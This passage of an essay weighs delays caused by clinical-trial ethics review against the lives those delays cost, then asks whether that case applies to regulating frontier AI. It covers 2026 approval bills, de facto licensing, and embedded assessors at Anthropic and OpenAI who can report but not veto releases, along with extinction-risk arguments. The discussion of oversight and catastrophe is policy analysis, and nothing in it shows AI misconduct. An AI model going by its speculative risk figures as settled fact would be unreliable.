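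He thinks delay leaves the total amount of research, and the number of lives it saves, roughly the same, mainly because researchers work on other projects while they wait.

This is plausible where researchers' time limits the pace of research. A scientist who can run only one study at a time can apply for permission for the next one before finishing the first. If approval arrives before she is free to start, review adds only paperwork. But a large heart attack trial has to wait for thousands of people to have heart attacks, and a trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner. Working on other projects does not speed up those results. Whitney estimated that low enrolment added two and a half years to SUPPORT, the trial in premature babies. Doctors treating such babies had to wait for the answer, whatever else the investigators did in the meantime.

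The Australian survey also gives some reason to doubt that the total stays the same. An ethics submission took 12 hours on average, and most centres told Christie and colleagues that this work limited how many other trials they could join.

Hunter's argument works better for the other preparations for a trial, which can continue while a board deliberates. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, timed the start of nine large heart trials. Ethics approval and the related paperwork took a median of 132 days, and contracts took 143. About half of the sites finished their contracts first and then waited a median of 30 more days for approval. At most of the others, the contract caused the delay. Abolishing review would therefore have saved much less than 132 days at a typical site.

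Using a central board instead of a local one might also save time. Sites with a central board enrolled their first patient after a median of 199 days, compared with 287 days at sites with a local board. The sites may have differed in other ways, so the type of board may not explain the whole gap.

### The 2026 dispute over delay

Joshua Pearce, who works at an engineering and innovation centre at Western University in Ontario, reopened the argument in a bioethics journal. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) proposed that people with fatal illnesses should decide for themselves how much risk to accept in a trial. Boards would make sure these patients had good information, and independent monitors could still stop a trial that proved dangerous.

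Pearce claims that delays from ethics approval cause far more deaths than they prevent, but most of his evidence is about licensing drugs for sale. He cites a 1973 study of an American law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. He also cites a median lag of 1,004 days between American and Chinese approval of drugs for rare diseases. National drug regulators were responsible for that lag, not review boards.

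Two bioethicists, Robert Steel and Min-Fu Tsan, replied. By Pearce's account, Steel agreed that delays are unacceptable if they cause more deaths than they prevent, but worried that giving patients a role in running trials could add bureaucracy. Tsan defended the present system. According to Pearce, he wrote that there was "no data" to show that review delays trials, and that the revised Common Rule's single-board requirement had ended any delays from multiple boards. Tsan also accused Pearce of confusing research with treatment, and said that dying patients could already get experimental drugs under the Right to Try Act of 2018.

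Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, answered that only a handful of patients a year get drugs through that Act, because it does not require companies to supply them. He added that the single-board rule does not cover trials that drug companies pay for, and that researchers were still reporting duplicate local reviews in 2023. As evidence that review causes delay, he cited 784 days to open a site in a stroke trial, 216 days to get board approval in a trauma trial, and a fall from 63 days to 18.8 days when one board reorganised its work.

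The 784-day figure comes from *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial* (de Jonge, Reinink and colleagues, 2021). It covers the time from the first submission to a regulator to the opening of a hospital site in Europe. The main ethics committees took a median of 87 days. Contracts with hospitals took 194 days and were the slowest step in opening a site.

The 216 days have a similar problem, because most of them were not spent waiting for a board to decide. Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of time to regulatory approval in an exception from informed consent*, studied a trial that planned to enrol badly injured patients without asking them first. American rules require researchers to consult the local community before they do this. The 216 days began with a planning call and included that consultation, which should take four months by itself.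 It is fair to attribute the time spent on consultation to ethics rules, but not to a board's decision-making.

The fall from 63 days to 18.8 is better evidence because it measures a board's own speed. If the board can do the job in 19 days, it was wasting people's time when it took 63. But a trial would start 44 days sooner only if everything else was ready.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* is also hard to reconcile with Tsan's denial. Researchers sent one protocol, for an observational study of brain injury, to 66 European boards, and the median wait for the approval needed to start was 114 days. The fastest approvals took one day, in Serbia and Romania, and the slowest took 535, in Britain. Because the protocol was the same everywhere, its risks cannot explain the difference. Review does delay research, but in most of these studies the delay was weeks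 or a few months, not the seven months or two years that Pearce's larger figures suggest.

### Does delay "cause" deaths?

A reader of Alexander's review who signs as JDK rejected the idea of counting deaths from delay. JDK argued that a board does not cause anyone's death by stopping a study, because saying that a patient might have lived if the study had gone ahead is different from saying that the board killed the patient.

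Alexander replied with an example. A surgeon clamps a patient's blood vessel, which is safe for one minute but fatal after that. Someone bursts in and holds the surgeon back until the patient dies. Alexander would say the intruder caused the death, and he thinks a court would agree, although the intruder only prevented the surgeon from removing the clamp.

The example counts against JDK's general claim, because preventing a rescue can plainly cause a death. But it is less like a board's decision than Alexander suggests. The surgeon knows how to save this patient, whereas a researcher does not yet know whether a treatment works, and most of the people who might benefit are strangers to everyone involved. Nobody can therefore name the victims of a delay, but if the treatment turns out to work, some people will have died who would have lived had the result come sooner.

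Even so, a board can cause deaths in this sense without doing anything wrong. If it stops a researcher from testing a useful drug on people who have refused to take part, patients elsewhere may die because the result comes late, but the researcher had no right to get it that way. Another of Alexander's readers similarly said that the law and most people's morality do not let a doctor endanger one patient simply because strangers may benefit later. This reasoning does little to excuse a board that spends months arguing over the wording of a harmless questionnaire, since nobody's rights are at stake.

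## Does the case against review boards apply to AI regulation?

Most people who have applied the argument to artificial intelligence belong to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists, including Alexander, are an online community centred on the forum LessWrong. They try to reason more accurately, and many fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort, and many share that fear. Some people in these movements cite IRBs as a warning against regulating AI. Others would like similar boards for AI, because they think almost anything that slows it down is worthwhile.

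### Crawford's case against review-and-approval

Jason Crawford belongs to a third group, the progress movement, which wants to remove obstacles to new technology. In a May 2023 essay, Crawford (2023) started from Alexander's review of Whitney's book and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. He concluded that "review-and-approval", his term for any regulation that forbids an activity until a reviewer approves it, is broken. His complaint is broader than Schneider's complaint about event licensing in research, because it also covers drugs, power stations and building projects.

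Crawford's main example is the FDA. A 1906 law let the agency's forerunner punish companies that sold fraudulent medicines, but did not let it vet drugs before they were sold. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking an antibiotic that a company had dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. Congress then required the FDA to check that new drugs were safe, though a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not reply within 60 days. After thalidomide, a sedative that causes birth defects, harmed some 10,000 babies in Europe, Congress in 1962 also required proof that drugs work and ended automatic approval. Crawford thinks the agency is now far too cautious.

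Lawsuits, like disasters, can make rules stricter. Early environmental impact statements, which American agencies must write before major projects, were fewer than ten typed pages long. Those finished in 2020 took an average of 4.8 years. Nuclear regulators want radiation exposure to be as low as "reasonably achievable". Crawford objects that whenever a plant becomes cheaper to run, the regulator can reasonably ask the owner to spend the savings on more safety, so nuclear power can never undercut its rivals. He admits that some other countries apply the same standard more sensibly.

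Crawford repeats Alexander's faulty account of the 1998 crackdown and his very high estimate of deaths from delay, but Crawford's other examples don't depend on either. A bigger problem is that the FDA's history partly supports advance approval. Under the 1906 law the agency could act against the poisonous antibiotic only after people had begun to die, whereas its later powers let it keep thalidomide off the American market. Advance approval also can't always be the problem, because Crawford lists driving licences, which are a form of it, among the rules that seem to have worked without doing much damage.

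He suggests liability as an alternative. In the early twentieth century, new laws made it easier for injured factory workers to claim compensation, which gave owners a reason to make their factories safer. Injury rates eventually fell by about 90 per cent. He does not claim that liability would solve everything, and he mentions AI only in passing.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that making OpenAI liable for everything its models do might slow AI more than IRBs slow science. The commenter cited a Lyme disease vaccine that regulators had approved but that left the market because of worries about lawsuits. Crawford agreed that lawmakers would have to choose carefully whom to hold liable, since nobody blames the phone company when criminals plan a robbery by telephone.

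Another commenter pointed out that the worst a court can do to a company is bankrupt it. A company worth $100 billion therefore has no financial reason to guard more carefully against a trillion-dollar disaster than against a $100 billion one. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the sum that insurers can pay, and nobody would be left to sue if an AI killed everyone.

### Overregulation as a brake

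In one of the replies to his review that Alexander collected, a reader wondered whether an IRB model might help slow AI research. The reader could think of seven reasons it wouldn't work, but was gloomy enough to want to "throw every snowball we have at the train".

Alexander answered that IRBs have less legal power than people assume. Doctors submit to them mainly because federal funders, journals, the FDA and employers require it, and an AI company could avoid all four. He did not know whether any branch of government could impose review regardless of funding. But the FDA already regulates drug trials that companies pay for themselves, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

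A pseudonymous LessWrong post of 2022 went further and proposed an FDA for AI because its author thought the real FDA was so good at stopping things. The author wanted vague laws that covered every worry a politician might have, from jobs to discrimination, so that developers would spend time on forms instead of building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything). The author guessed that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy had at least a 5 per cent chance of halting such work indefinitely, and argued that the world would still gain a few years if China carried on, and that governments often copy each other's rules anyway.

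One commenter feared that this would backfire, because Google's DeepMind could easily pay for compliance but a small non-profit trying to make AI safe might have to close. Alexander had similarly complained that IRB paperwork favours large organisations. Another commenter thought this outcome unlikely, because regulators usually go after products that reach consumers.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this fear with very short stories. In one, a safety researcher suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities, but she has to drop the matter and improve its recognition of people with facial tattoos because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. In another, officials refuse computing power for a harmless study of how models work, while defence contractors get theirs by filling in a web form. The author cites IRBs as a reason to expect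 such outcomes.

The stories are invented, and the author doesn't expect all of them to come true, but they show a weakness in the plan to slow AI with bad regulation. Slowing AI helps only if dangerous work slows more than safety work, and a deliberately clumsy law could easily do the opposite.

One reader objected that aircraft makers face several of the same problems, yet flying is probably safer with regulation than without it. The reply was that people disagree far more about what makes AI safe than about what makes flying safe. This difference matters because an inspector who doesn't know what causes accidents can enforce strict rules that don't prevent them.

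### Which parts of the argument carry over

The argument from IRBs to AI needs five claims:

1. People blame reviewers for harm they allowed, but not for benefits they held up.
2. Rules therefore tighten after each scandal and almost never loosen.
3. The work that reviewers delay would save lives on balance.
4. The harm that unreviewed work does is small, and society can recover from it.
5. Review of AI would share these features.

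People who fear an AI catastrophe can accept what the argument says about blame and about tightening rules. The author who wanted an FDA for AI was counting on both effects. But they reject the idea that harm done without review is small and recoverable. A medical trial mostly endangers the people who join it, and Whitney found very few unexpected deaths. A commenter defending the proposed AI regulator said that without the FDA some patients might do better and others worse, but without a regulator for AI everyone might die.

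The claims about blame and tightening rules can be true even if AI is extremely dangerous, because they describe how officials behave, whatever they are reviewing. Officials who refuse too many applications do harm when the applicants want to hand out questionnaires, but the same habit could be valuable if one application in a hundred would end in disaster.

But fear of blame will make officials look hardest for the kinds of harm that have already caused a scandal, such as a model that discriminates or gives dangerous medical advice. It gives them less reason to look for an unprecedented catastrophe, which has caused no scandal and, if it killed everyone, would leave nobody to blame them. So an AI regulator could become stricter every year and still overlook the danger it was created to prevent. For anyone worried about extinction, this is a more serious objection than delay.

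Rules don't always tighten, either. Another LessWrong commenter asked why the process had never begun for insecure software, even though hackers had taken down hospitals. The commenter said software companies had suffered little more than embarrassment.

### Does delaying AI cost lives?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the fear of superintelligence with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his work has influenced both rationalists and effective altruists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that delay would also do great harm. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die anyway. He estimates that people would live for about 1,400 years on average if superintelligence kept them as healthy as they are in their early twenties, whereas the average person now has about 40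 years left. On those figures, building it would increase the average number of years people have left even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

That figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A regulator usually has to decide whether to wait, which calls for a very different calculation. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, but it would save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A month's delay would need to lower it by only about 0.06 points.

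Nobody knows how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Whitney and Schneider could use the ISIS-2 trial's measurement of how much a heart attack treatment helped, but the benefit and the danger of superintelligence are both guesses. In Bostrom's models, it is often best to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full use. That would allow a short safety review before release, but not one that lasts years.

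He also counts only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had written that for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The comparison with surgery is also weak on consent, a central concern of IRBs. A patient agrees to an operation, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence, and some of them would refuse.

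### Alexander's view of AI regulation

Alexander criticizes IRBs and the FDA for excessive caution, but in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans. The governor vetoed it.

Alexander came closest to reconciling his views on review boards and AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a post of March 2023. He accepted that overregulating nuclear power had been a mistake. But he argued that a gambler should never stake everything on one bet, even a favourable one, because a single loss ends the game. Civilisation could survive losing its bets on most new technologies, and he doubts that this is true of advanced AI. The post was about nuclear power rather than IRBs, but the same reasoning would let him oppose strict review of a questionnaire and support strict control of a superintelligence.

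Alexander does not treat AI policy as an easy question. *Pause For Thought*, his account of a 2023 debate organised by an effective altruist, describes participants who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. In their rough outline of a successful pause, governments would ban the most powerful models and either leave smaller ones unregulated or put them under an agency like the FDA. In *Open Thread 427* (2026), he wrote that there are good objections to a pause, but complained that public debate seldom reaches them because people keep wrongly assuming that one country would have to pause alone.

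Alexander also thinks that time may be short. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

The argument about gambling explains why AI deserves more caution than a questionnaire, but it gives no reason to think that officials would exercise that caution sensibly. Alexander doubts that they do so with IRBs.

### Approval proposals in late 2026

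The United States already has something close to advance approval for the most powerful models. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing them in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) called the result licensing in practice and pointed out that the public could not tell which models it covered. Universities similarly had to guess at the rules after the suspensions of the late 1990s.

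Several members of Congress want to put approval into law. A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Three later proposals leave stronger state laws alone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in December:

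| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, both parties) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

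Only the MONITOR Act fully matches Crawford's description of review-and-approval. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so it combines liability, which Crawford prefers, with advance review, which he rejects. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

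A fourth bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require a federal permit even to work on advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that the head of a new department could decide what counts as "advanced" and change the threshold as the technology develops. Anyone who believes in a regulatory ratchet has reason to worry about that power, since the department head could extend the permit system to weaker models without asking Congress.

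None of these politicians' proposals depends on rationalist or effective altruist ideas about IRBs. They would also cover far fewer cases than IRBs, which review huge numbers of studies, most of them harmless, because only a few companies build the most powerful models. The complaint that review wastes effort on trivial projects is therefore weaker against these proposals, as long as the threshold for review stays high.

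Critics still object to the delay. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that a company earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay hurts the company. His argument was about money rather than lives, but companies that earn less may build less, which could eventually harm patients if AI speeds up medical research.

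US states have mostly avoided requiring advance approval. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on openness, written safety frameworks and incident reports.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of the FDA would suit advanced AI badly. They worried more that reviewers would not know what to test than that reviews would be too cautious. A drug is a definite product that a company can test on patients, but when many firms adapt and combine the same AI model, it is hard to say what the product is. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms either. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that better tests and experience with other rules would make an approval system more workable.

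### Assessors who cannot stop a release

Two AI companies have begun to let outsiders watch them without giving those outsiders a veto. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can ask for narrow cuts to their reports but can't suppress them.

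OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Neither company's description gives the assessors the power to stop a release.

More companies will soon have outside reviewers of some kind. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. He later introduced the MONITOR Act.

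Assessors without a veto avoid much of what Schneider and Crawford object to. They cannot delay a model for months over the wording of a form, and they have less reason to protect themselves by refusing everything, because the company makes the decision. Publishing their assessments also addresses Whitney's complaint that outsiders cannot check an IRB's decisions, because people can find out if an assessor warned of a danger that never appeared or missed one that did.

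The weakness is that a company can read a warning and release the model anyway. For most products that might be tolerable, since the courts or the public could punish the company afterwards. But punishment afterwards would not reassure someone who expects the first serious mistake to be one humanity cannot recover from. The SAFE AI Act would address this by letting the government act on its evaluators' findings, but officials with that power would again have to worry about being blamed.
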